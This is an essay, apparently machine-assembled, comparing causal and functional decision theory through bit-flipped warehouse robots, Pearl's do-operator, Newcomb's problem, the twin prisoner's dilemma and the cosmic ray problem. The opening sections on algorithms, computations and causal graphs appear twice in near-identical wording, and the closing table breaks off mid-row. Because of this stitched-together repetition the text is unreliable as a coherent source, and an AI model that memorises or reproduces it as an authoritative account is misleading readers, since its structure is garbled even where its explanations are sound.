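# Choosing a physical act or choosing the output of a computation

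## Changing what a machine does versus changing what its program computes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose between options. Most decision theories have the agent suppose that it takes each option in turn and compare what would follow, but they disagree about what exactly it should suppose. Causal decision theory (CDT) has it suppose that its body or hardware does something different, while everything that this movement does not cause stays the same. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, has it suppose that its reasoning reaches a different conclusion everywhere that reasoning is run. This makes no difference to most everyday choices, but it matters when something else in the world runs a copy of the agent's reasoning or predicts its conclusion.

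Suppose two robots of the same make work in warehouses, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both run the same program and receive the same input, a 400-gram parcel. The program returns 0 or 1, which each robot stores in a register, a small slot of memory in its processor. The robot's arm sends the parcel left if the register holds 0 and right if it holds 1. On this input the program returns 0, so both parcels go left.

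Now suppose a cosmic ray hits the chip in Oslo just after the program finishes and turns the stored 0 into a 1, an error engineers call a bit flip. The Oslo arm moves right. Nothing changes in Lima, because the ray hit only the Oslo chip. An engineer who ran the program on her laptop to predict what the Oslo robot would do still sees a 0, and her prediction is now wrong.

Suppose instead that the program returns 1 for a 400-gram parcel. Then both registers hold 1, both arms move right, the laptop shows 1, and the engineer's forecast is correct. The Oslo arm moves as it did in the cosmic ray story, but almost everything around it is different.

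This last supposition leaves the program and its input unchanged, so it is different from supposing that both warehouses receive a software update. A deterministic program can correctly return only one answer on a given input, so it is logically impossible for it to correctly return the other one. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they have not agreed on how to evaluate one. Supposing a bit flip raises no such difficulty, since bits do sometimes flip.

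### Computation, algorithm and implementation

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), from which FDT descends, distinguishes an algorithm from a computation, a distinction that is lost in ordinary speech. An algorithm is a general procedure whose output may vary with its inputs, such as "multiply by three". A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, such as 678 × 987, and it has exactly one correct output, here 669,186. The robots' program is an algorithm. It might return 0 for a 400-gram parcel and 1 for a two-kilogram one, so two robots with the same program and different parcels can act differently even when both work correctly. The program applied to 400 grams is a computation, so robots that carry it out correctly must give the same answer.

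An implementation is a physical system whose states carry out a computation. The Oslo robot, the Lima robot and the laptop are all implementations, although the laptop looks nothing like a warehouse robot. A malfunction in an implementation doesn't change what the program computes. After the cosmic ray, the Oslo register holds a 1, but the program's correct output for 400 grams is still 0. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too, even if their designs differ, but she can't be certain, because a cosmic ray may have struck the circuitry.

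Philosophers describe part of this contrast with an older pair of terms, "type" and "token", which C. S. Peirce introduced. Wetzel's *Type/token distinction* (1998) repeats his illustration: English has only one word "the", while a printed page has many. Each patch of ink is a token, an object with a place and a date, and the word itself is the type, which is abstract. Smudging one "the" leaves the others on the page unchanged, but if English spelled the word differently, all of them would look different. In the warehouse, the Oslo robot's storing a 0 this morning is a token, and the type is what all runs of the program on 400 grams have in common, wherever and whenever they happen. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a CDT agent intervenes on the token of its action and an FDT agent intervenes on the type.

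### Causal graphs and do(X = x)

"Intervenes" has a precise meaning from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Pearl represents a situation as a causal graph, which is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly influences. In the usual vocabulary, as in the textbook chapter *Intervention*, the variable at the tail of an arrow is the parent of the variable at its head. The variables you can reach from a variable by following arrows forward are downstream of it. No path of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

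Yudkowsky explains the method with a slippery sidewalk. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler influence whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. With numbers attached, the graph yields the probability of any complete state of affairs as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents (the bar means "given"):

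p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

An intervention, written do(X = x), changes the graph in three steps:

1. Set the variable X to the value x.
2. Cut every arrow that leads into X, so that its usual causes no longer bear on it.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream of X, and leave the rest alone.

For do(WET = yes), which corresponds to emptying a bucket over the sidewalk, the fourth factor drops out of the product and the others stay. Yudkowsky uses illustrative figures to show how this differs from seeing a wet sidewalk. He puts the chance of summer at 25%, the chance of no rain in summer at 80%, and the chance that the sprinkler is on in summer at 30%. The chance that it is summer, dry, and the sprinkler off is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 14%, and it is still 14% after the bucket is emptied. But someone who sees a wet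 sidewalk without having poured anything should think this combination very unlikely, since rain and the sprinkler are what normally wet the sidewalk. Even with the arrows cut, the wetness has a cause, which is the bucket.

The graph for the robots needs a variable, OUTPUT, for what the program returns when the input is 400 grams. OUTPUT has arrows to the Oslo register, the Lima register and the laptop, and each register has an arrow to its own arm. A variable for what the agent's hardware does on this occasion, such as the Oslo register, is an act node, and a variable for the result of the abstract computation, such as OUTPUT, is an output node. The same three steps can be applied to both kinds of node.

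| Variable | As things are | do(OSLO REGISTER = 1) | do(OUTPUT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUTPUT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oslo register | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oslo arm | left | right | right |
| Lima register | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lima arm | left | left | right |
| Laptop forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One can reasonably doubt that OUTPUT belongs in a causal graph, since registers and arms are physical things and the result of a multiplication is not. Yudkowsky argues for including it with a thought experiment. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to display the result of 678 × 987 at moments so close together that no signal can pass between them. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and know that they work. You have not worked out the answer yourself, but a reliable source has told you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance.

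Suppose a graph contains only the physical history of the calculators, back to the factory that made them. Since you already know everything about their physical starting state, the graph wrongly treats your uncertainties about the two displays as independent. The chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. Yudkowsky observes that you would not pay ten cents for it. You expect the displays to match, and a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display, represents that expectation.

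Yudkowsky adds that the node represents a person's uncertainty about a calculation, and that he is not claiming that numbers exist somewhere and physically affect hardware. His argument seems good to me as far as it goes, but it concerns what to expect. It leaves open whether someone making a choice should set the output node with a do-operation, and Yudkowsky grants that one can use his diagrams without adopting his decision theory.

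## Changing what a machine does versus changing what its program computes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose between options. In most theories, the agent supposes that it takes each option in turn and compares what would follow, but the theories disagree about what the agent should suppose. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent supposes that its own body or hardware does something different, while everything that this movement does not cause stays the same. In the newer functional decision theory (FDT), the agent supposes that its reasoning reaches a different conclusion, both in itself and everywhere else the same reasoning runs. This difference doesn't affect most everyday choices, but it matters when something else in the world runs a copy of the agent's reasoning or predicts its conclusion.

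Suppose two robots of the same make sort parcels, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Both run the same program, which returns 0 or 1, and both receive the same input, a parcel that weighs 400 grams. Each robot stores the program's answer in a register, a small slot of memory in its processor. The robot's arm sends the parcel left if the register holds 0 and right if it holds 1. On this input the program returns 0, so both parcels go left.

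Now suppose a cosmic ray hits the chip in Oslo just after the program finishes and turns the stored 0 into a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. The Oslo arm moves right. Nothing changes in Lima, because the ray hit only the Oslo chip. An engineer who ran the program on her laptop to forecast the Oslo robot's behaviour still has a 0 on her screen, and her forecast is now wrong.

Suppose instead that the program returns 1 for a 400-gram parcel. Both registers hold 1, both arms move right, the laptop shows 1, and the engineer's forecast is correct. The Oslo arm moves right, as it did in the cosmic ray story, but almost everything else is different.

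This last supposition keeps the program and its input fixed, so it does not involve a software update that reaches both warehouses. A deterministic program can correctly return only one output on a given input, so it is logically impossible for it to correctly return the other one. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of how to evaluate one. Supposing a bit flip raises no such difficulty, since bits do sometimes flip.

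### Computation, algorithm and implementation

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the forerunner of FDT, distinguishes an algorithm from a computation, a distinction that ordinary speech blurs. An algorithm is a general procedure whose output may vary with its inputs, such as "multiply by three". A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, such as 678 × 987, and has exactly one correct output, here 669,186. The robots' program is an algorithm. It might return 0 for a 400-gram parcel and 1 for a two-kilogram one, so two robots running it on different parcels can act differently even if both work correctly. The program applied to 400 grams is a computation, so all robots that carry it out correctly get the same answer.

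An implementation is a physical system whose states carry out a computation. Each robot is an implementation, and so is the laptop, despite their physical differences. An implementation can malfunction, but this does not change the correct output of the computation. After the cosmic ray, the Oslo register holds a 1, but the program's correct output for 400 grams is still 0. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of two calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other will show 7336 too, even if their designs differ, but she cannot be certain because a cosmic ray may have struck the circuitry.

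Part of this contrast matches the older distinction between "type" and "token", terms introduced by C. S. Peirce. Wetzel (1998), in *Type/token distinction*, repeats Peirce's illustration that English has only one word "the", while a printed page has many. Each patch of ink is a token, an object with a place and a date, and the word is the type, which is abstract. Smudging one "the" leaves the others unchanged, but if English spelled the word differently, all of them would look different. In the warehouse, the Oslo robot storing a 0 this morning is a token, and the type is what all runs of the program on 400 grams have in common. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent intervenes on the token of its action and an FDT agent intervenes on the type.

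### Causal graphs and do(X = x)

The precise meaning of "intervenes" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Pearl represents a situation as a causal graph, which is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly influences. In the usual terminology, as in the textbook chapter *Intervention*, the variable at the tail of an arrow is the parent of the variable at its head. A variable is downstream of another if it can be reached from it by following arrows forward. No path of arrows may lead back to where it started.

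Yudkowsky explains the method with a slippery sidewalk. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and sprinkler influence whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. With numbers attached, the graph yields the probability of any complete state of affairs as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents (the bar means "given"):

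p(season) × p(rain | season) × p(sprinkler | season) × p(wet | rain, sprinkler) × p(slippery | wet)

An intervention, written do(X = x), changes the graph in three steps:

1. Set the variable X to the value x.
2. Cut every arrow that leads into X, so that its usual causes no longer bear on it.
3. Recompute whatever lies downstream of X, and leave the rest alone.

For do(WET = yes), which corresponds to emptying a bucket over the sidewalk, the fourth factor drops out of the product and the others stay. In Yudkowsky's illustrative figures, the chance of summer is 25%, the chance of no rain in summer is 80%, and the chance that the sprinkler is on in summer is 30%. The chance that it is summer, without rain and with the sprinkler off, is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 14%. Emptying the bucket leaves it at 14%. But a person who sees a wet sidewalk without having poured anything should think this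 combination very unlikely, because rain and the sprinkler are what normally wet the sidewalk.

The robots' graph needs a variable OUTPUT, which stands for what the program returns on 400 grams. Arrows run from OUTPUT to the Oslo register, the Lima register and the laptop, and from each register to its own arm. An act node, such as the Oslo register, stands for what the agent's hardware does on this occasion, while an output node, such as OUTPUT, stands for the result of the abstract computation. The same three steps work on either kind of node.

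| Variable | As things are | do(OSLO REGISTER = 1) | do(OUTPUT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUTPUT | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oslo register | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Oslo arm | left | right | right |
| Lima register | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lima arm | left | left | right |
| Laptop forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 |

It is open to doubt whether OUTPUT belongs in a causal graph, because the result of a multiplication, unlike a register or an arm, is not a physical thing. Yudkowsky defends the node with a thought experiment about two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to display the result of 678 × 987, so close together in time that no signal can pass between them. An inspector has examined both, transistor by transistor, and knows that they work. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a 50% chance.

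If a graph contains only the physical history of the calculators, back to the factory that made them, it wrongly implies that the inspector's uncertainties about the two displays are independent, because she already knows the calculators' physical starting state and nothing else on the graph links them. The chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would then be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and a ticket paying $100 if that happened would be worth $25. Yudkowsky observes that nobody in her position would pay ten cents for it. She expects the displays to match, whatever they show, and the graph can represent this with a node for the answer to 678 × 987 and an arrow from it to each display.

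He adds that the node represents a person's uncertainty about a calculation, and that he is not claiming that numbers exist somewhere and push on hardware. The argument is good, but it concerns what to expect and doesn't settle whether someone making a choice should set the output node. Yudkowsky grants that one can use his diagrams without adopting his decision theory.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

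In two standard problems, a great deal of money depends on the choice of node. The physicist William Newcomb devised one of them, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent may take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take box B alone. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes hold.

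| | Predictor forecast "B alone" | Predictor forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking B alone. But agents who take B alone find the million 99% of the time and average $990,000, while agents who take both average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

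The story leaves open how the predictor makes her predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, so the agent in effect has a twin in the predictor's mind. The engineer with the laptop is this kind of predictor.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know they reason the same way.

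| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| I defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The entries are my payoffs, and they are the same four numbers in the same places as in Newcomb's problem. Each is the sum of $1,000,000 if the twin cooperates and $1,000 if I defect, so my own choice settles only the thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends in the same way on the forecast, and the thousand on whether the agent takes box A.

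In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis describes a version of the dilemma in which each prisoner may take or leave a thousand dollars, and gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. Replacing the other prisoner's choice with a prediction of one's own choice gives Newcomb's problem. For Lewis, the surest way to predict someone's choice is to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch what it does. The replica could be "a pattern of bits in a computer" or beads on an abacus rather than flesh and blood.

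The replica does not have to be a good one either. Lewis works out how reliable a forecast must be before the two ways of looking at the problem conflict. Let *a* be the agent's confidence that the forecast is right if she takes the thousand, and *b* her confidence that it is right if she leaves it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, so it treats her choice as evidence about the forecast. It values taking the thousand at $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 and leaving it at *b* × $1,000,000. Leaving it has the higher value once the average of *a* and *b* exceeds 0.5005, so a forecaster barely better than a coin toss is enough to produce the conflict.

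Suppose the two robots play the twins' game for their owners, with 0 meaning "cooperate" and 1 meaning "defect". If the program actually returns 0, each owner would receive $1,000,000. Under do(OSLO REGISTER = 1), the Oslo robot defects alone and its owner receives $1,001,000, a gain of $1,000, while the owner in Lima gets nothing. Under do(OUTPUT = 1), both robots defect and each owner receives $1,000, a loss of $999,000. If the program actually returns 1, changing only the Oslo register to 0 costs the Oslo owner $1,000, while changing the output to 0 gains him $999,000. CDT therefore recommends defecting, and FDT recommends cooperating.

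Pearl's method allows an intervention on any variable in a model, so it does not settle which of these calculations should guide a choice. *Intervention* distinguishes this freedom from control, which a person has only over the variables whose values she can set. The value in the Oslo robot's single register moves one arm, but the robot also runs a computation whose answer appears in Lima and on the engineer's laptop. When a chooser in this position considers acting otherwise, should she suppose that her own hardware does something different, or that the computation she runs has a different output?

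## Causal decision theory: supposing a different physical act

A causal decision theorist answers that the chooser should suppose a change in her own hardware, and then perform the act with the best expected result. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT, write its rule in Pearl's notation:

choice = argmax over a of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Here a is an available act, ACT is the act node, OBS stands for the agent's observations, and x is what she has observed. V is the value of the outcome, in dollars in the cases below, and E is its expected value, the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. "Argmax over a" picks the act with the highest expected value. EDT's rule is the same, with ACT = a in place of do(ACT = a), so an EDT agent updates all her beliefs on her act.

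Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a woman who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who hears that she picked up the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if there is no such man, taking the $1 would leave her $99 poorer than taking the $100. She should base her decision on that loss, which the do-operation calculates.

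### Newcomb's problem with the forecast held fixed

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a causal graph for a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the prediction, from the prediction to box B, and from both box B and the act to the outcome. No arrow runs from the act to box B, because the predictor finished her work before the agent chose.

Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be predisposed to one-box or to two-box. If she learned that she had taken B alone, she would conclude that she had the one-boxing predisposition and that box B was 99% likely to be full. But do(ACT = B alone) cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the act is no longer evidence of the predisposition. The chance that box B is full stays at 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%.

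The agent need not start from 50%. Let p be whatever probability she gives to box B being full. Neither do(ACT = B alone) nor do(ACT = both) changes p, so the two acts are worth:

- B alone: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = p × $1,000,000
- Both: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Chance that box B is full (p) | Taking B alone | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
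| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row, so a CDT agent takes both without needing to know p. If she understands her own reasoning, she can see that the predictor will have foreseen it, and she should put p at about 1%. She then values taking both at $11,000, which is what agents who take both receive on average, and an FDT agent would give that act the same value. They disagree about the value of taking B alone, which she puts at $10,000 and an FDT agent puts at $990,000.

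### A disturbance after the predictor has left

The $10,000 figure makes sense if one asks what sort of event could change the act and nothing else in the graph. Suppose a robot plays Newcomb's problem for its owner, and that a 0 in its register makes the arm take box B alone while a 1 makes it take both boxes. The program returns 1. The engineer, who is the predictor, ran the same program on her laptop an hour ago, saw a 1 and left box B empty. Under do(REGISTER = 0), as after the cosmic ray in Oslo, the program's output and the forecast do not change, so box B is still empty. The arm takes box B alone and the owner gets nothing.

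The timing of such a disturbance matters. If something had altered the program before the engineer ran it, she would have seen a 0 and filled box B. CDT accounts for this, because an event before the forecast can cause the forecast. Yudkowsky imagines offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to take only box B. The agent would eagerly accept before the predictor makes her prediction, because the commitment raises the chance of finding the million, but would refuse if the offer came an hour after the predictor had left.

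Pearl's surgery does not specify what makes the act different. In the sidewalk example, a bucket of water made the sidewalk wet, but the graph for Newcomb's problem contains nothing comparable. The philosophers who first worked out CDT stated it with counterfactuals, conditionals about what would happen if something were so, and they had to explain what makes such a conditional true. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if he performed it. In the philosopher Kevin Dorst's presentation of their formula, the agent takes the probability of the counterfactual "if I did A, this state would obtain" for each possible state, multiplies it by the state's desirability, and adds up the products.

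Lewis gave an account of such counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). If the laws of nature and the state of the world yesterday together fix what I do today, any world where I act differently must have different laws or a past that differs all the way back. Lewis proposed that we normally consider a world that matches ours exactly until shortly before the act. A small, local event that breaks our laws, which he called a miracle, then changes the act, and afterward events follow our laws again. One of his examples is President Nixon pressing a button that starts a nuclear war. To consider what would have followed, we can leave the history of the Cold War as it was and suppose that a few extra neurons fired in Nixon's brain just before he pressed the button.

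An agent who takes both boxes can reason in the same way about taking only box B. If she had taken only B, a few of her neurons would have fired differently a moment earlier, long after the predictor left, so the forecast and the contents of box B would have been the same. This late miracle requires no earlier change, whereas a cosmic ray must already have been on its way before it struck. The difference doesn't matter here, because neither event changes the program or the forecast.

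Gibbard and Harper allow for an infallible predictor, meaning one who always in fact predicts correctly. *Two-boxing is irrational* considers the conditionals "if I took B alone, she would have predicted that" and "if I took both, she would have predicted that". On Gibbard and Harper's reading, the conditional about the act I don't perform is false, which is odd because the predictor never errs. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals work this way. Suppose, for example, that someone known to insist on eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at eight. We can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. But the paper lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate the reading they want, so ordinary usage doesn't settle which supposition an agent should use.

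A further difficulty is that Lewis's analysis may not explain, as he intended, why later events depend counterfactually on earlier ones and not the other way round. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga argues that it often fails to do so in ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. If Elga is right, small miracles alone do not guarantee that the past is held fixed. I doubt that this threatens the CDT verdict on Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any version of CDT recommends taking both boxes if it treats the act as causally independent of the prediction, whatever its formalism. On Pearl's approach, the direction of the arrows is an input to the calculation, so nobody has to derive it from a theory of miracles.

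### Treating one's own decision as an intervention

If do(ACT = a) works like a disturbance from outside, the question arises whether a decision is itself such a disturbance. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. In their view, it comes from the difference between conditioning on an event E and conditioning on I, an action to bring E about.

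We can add a switch to the Newcomb graph, with an arrow from it to ACT and three settings: "off", "B alone" and "both". When the switch is off, the agent's predisposition determines her act. At the other two settings, the switch determines the act, whatever her predisposition. An agent who learns that she took B alone with the switch off should be 99% confident that box B is full. If she instead learns that the switch was set to "B alone", she learns nothing about her predisposition, because nothing in the graph influences the switch, so her confidence stays at p. She conditions on what she has learned in both cases, but in the second she gets the probability that CDT uses.

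Stern (2019) summarises the result in *Decision and Intervention*. If agents all maximise conditional expected utility, those who represent themselves as intervening will act on CDT's advice, and those who represent themselves as not intervening will act on EDT's. Glymour and Meek take no stand on how agents should represent themselves. Hitchcock takes up their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* and lists among its lessons that we should understand CDT in terms of interventions. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls this view "interventionist decision theory" and traces it from Glymour and Meek through Pearl and Hitchcock to Stern.

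It's not obvious that a deliberating agent is entitled to see herself as intervening. The robot's program usually causes the value in its register, and the robot decides by running that program. If the robot represents its decision as an intervention on the register, it represents the decision as coming from somewhere other than the process that makes it. A human agent may find this picture more natural because she can't observe most of the causes of her choices, but her choices are still caused.

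The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that causal models contribute as much to CDT as this literature suggests. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, he discusses three problems with Glymour and Meek's proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the theories that Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in the early 1980s.

In Lewis's version, from *Causal decision theory* (1981), the agent divides her confidence among hypotheses about how outcomes depend causally on what she does now, and she does not have to imagine any disturbance. Newcomb's problem needs two hypotheses. If box B is full, taking it alone would bring $1,000,000 and taking both would bring $1,001,000. If box B is empty, the same acts would bring nothing and $1,000. She weights the hypotheses by her present confidence in each, p and 1 − p, and uses the same weights for both acts, so taking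 both again comes out $1,000 ahead. The comparison with a bit flip therefore fits the versions of CDT that use Pearl's surgery or Lewis's miracles better than it fits this one, although all of them hold the forecast fixed when the agent considers a different act.

### The Cosmic Ray Problem

An agent can evaluate her options as if a ray might change them without believing that a ray has struck. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem in which this distinction affects how much money an agent ends up with, although they designed it as an objection to EDT. An agent must take either $1 or $100. With a vanishingly small probability, a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

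An EDT agent who is almost certain that she will take the $1 thinks that if she took the $100, the most likely explanation would be a ray. Taking the $100 would therefore be bad news, worth $100 − $1,000, or −$900, so she takes the $1. Her belief about herself is then correct. She takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, and whenever that happens she ends up $900 worse off.

Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. The $100 looks worse to her than the $1 if she thinks that taking it would mean at least about a 10% chance of a ray. To think that, she must put the chance that her own reasoning will favour the $100 below roughly nine in a million. Few people are that sure of anything about themselves, and an agent with ordinary doubts would take the $100. But EDT's rule doesn't steer an agent away from this degree of certainty, and an agent who has it will find that her experience confirms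 it.

A CDT agent avoids the trap. In her graph, arrows run from the ray to her act and to the hospital bill. Applying either do(ACT = $100) or do(ACT = $1) cuts the arrow from the ray to her act, so the chance of a ray stays at one in a million. The expected cost of the check-up is a tenth of a cent either way, so she takes the $100, which is worth $99 more. If someone warns her that, by statistical coincidence, she only ever takes the $100 when a ray has hit her, she takes it anyway, which makes the warning false.

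This shows the limit of the comparison with a bit flip. Suppose the CDT agent initially expects to take the $1. When she considers taking the $100, she imagines that her reasoning settles on the $1 but her hand picks up the $100. That looks like a ray strike, but she does not add a hospital bill, because she has changed the act node and left the ray node alone. The surgery is a way of working out what the act would lead to, not an event she thinks might have happened.

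Her escape depends on what triggers the bill. Suppose instead that a monitor compares the output of her reasoning with what her hand does and charges her $1,000 for any mismatch. Her act now partly causes the charge. A CDT agent who is sure her reasoning will output $1 must then value taking the $100 at −$900, so she takes the $1, as the EDT agent did.

### Crediting an act only with what it brings about

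The case for CDT starts from the fact that, when the agent chooses, the predictor has gone and the million is either in box B or not. A friend who wished the agent well and could see into box B would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. Gibbard and Harper ask what would happen if one performed the act. The agent would get whatever is in box B, plus another $1,000 if she also took box A.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than evidence of one, so an agent should choose the act that best promotes a good outcome over the act that best indicates one. Lewis described agents who do the opposite as managing the news.

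The standard illustration is an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of those who have it develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A simple version of EDT recommends that she refrain, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, though more elaborate versions can recommend smoking. But she already either has the lesion or lacks it, so refraining only loses her the pleasure of smoking.

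Gibbard and Harper noticed that the smoking lesion problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, something the agent's act does not affect settles whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure thousand. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher James Joyce argued in 1999 that refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, so taking box B alone is too. On his view, one-boxers leave with more money because the predictor rewards irrationality, and we should not think less of a two-boxer who was unlucky enough to face a situation that punishes rational dispositions. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the agent should smoke but deny the analogy, because the predictor's mind contains a model of the agent and the lesion does not.

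Arguments for two-boxing often appeal to dominance. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. A student who hates studying is better off not studying whether she is going to pass or fail, but not studying would still be foolish, because studying affects whether she passes. Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only where the act makes no difference to the state. Dorst gives Gibbard and Harper's definition of this condition, on which a state is causally independent of the choice between A and B if it would obtain under A exactly when it would obtain under B. Box B would be full if the agent took it alone exactly when it would be full if she took both, so by this definition she may use dominance, and taking both dominates.

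Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument gives no independent support for CDT, because a CDT agent already assesses her options by holding everything fixed except the effects of her act. Someone who instead holds fixed the match between the prediction and the choice can also define dominance, and by her definition taking only B is better. I think this reply succeeds against the dominance argument, but the principle about credit still needs a separate answer.

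Joyce proved that any agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility, but the axioms leave open which hypothetical scenarios she should use to calculate it. He writes that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", not about what is valuable.

### The complaint that the act comes from the program

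The main complaint against CDT's supposition is that it ignores what the agent knows about where his act comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent who walks away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken only B, he says he would have left with nothing. His answer supposes that a predictor he knows to be perfect was wrong about this very choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to being handed a working calculator and asked to imagine that it shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

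A causal decision theorist can answer that it is easy to imagine the agent's physical act differing while the output of her computation stays the same. A calculator would display a number other than the one it computed if a ray struck its display circuit at the wrong moment. The calculator would then be malfunctioning, just as the agent's hand would no longer be following her reasoning.

The more important reply is that a supposition used to evaluate an act is not a belief. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this about decision theories in general. They write, "Hypotheticals are not themselves beliefs", and compare them to notes on scratch paper. A CDT agent who takes both boxes believes throughout that the predictor foresaw her choice. She expects box B to be empty and would turn down an even-odds bet that the forecast was wrong. An FDT agent also supposes something false, and logically impossible,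 when she considers the option she will not take. The complaint therefore can't be simply that the CDT agent imagines something untrue.

The objection must be that the agent leaves the wrong thing out of her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent who knows about the match between forecast and choice, but ignores it whenever she compares her options, will do worse in cases such as Death in Damascus. They describe CDT's surgeries as "impossible interventions". A defender of CDT can reply that she ignores the match because her act does not cause it. The match depends on her program, which a late change in her hardware does not alter. But if the agent is a program, a change that late comes after she has finished deciding, so she is evaluating an act that her deliberation would not have produced.

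## Functional decision theory: supposing a different output

An agent who wants to compare only acts her deliberation could produce has to suppose that the deliberation ends differently. In functional decision theory, she does this by setting the value of a node that represents the deliberation's output. CDT's graph for Newcomb's problem has no such node. The argument for adding one starts with Yudkowsky's example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune.

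### Why knowing the hardware is not enough

The inspector in that story knows both devices down to the transistor and gives a 50% chance to each of two possible answers to 678 × 987. A rule about causal graphs applies to her. If neither of two variables causes the other, and she knows all their common causes but none of their common effects, then learning the value of one should tell her nothing more about the other.

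Yudkowsky illustrates the rule in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, a reply to the decision theorist Gary Drescher. Someone copies a letter, seals the two copies in envelopes, and sends one to Mars and one to Venus. A person who has not read the letter can learn what the Venus envelope contains by opening the Mars one. A person who read the letter before it was copied already knows what both envelopes contain, so she learns nothing by opening either.

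The inspector resembles the person who read the letter, because she knows the complete state in which both calculators started. Under the rule, she should treat the two screens as independent, but her bets show that she does not. Suppose she can buy tickets that each pay $100 if the screens show a particular pair of numbers.

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Ticket's value if the screens were independent | Ticket's value to the inspector |
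|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | $25 | $50 |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | $25 | $50 |
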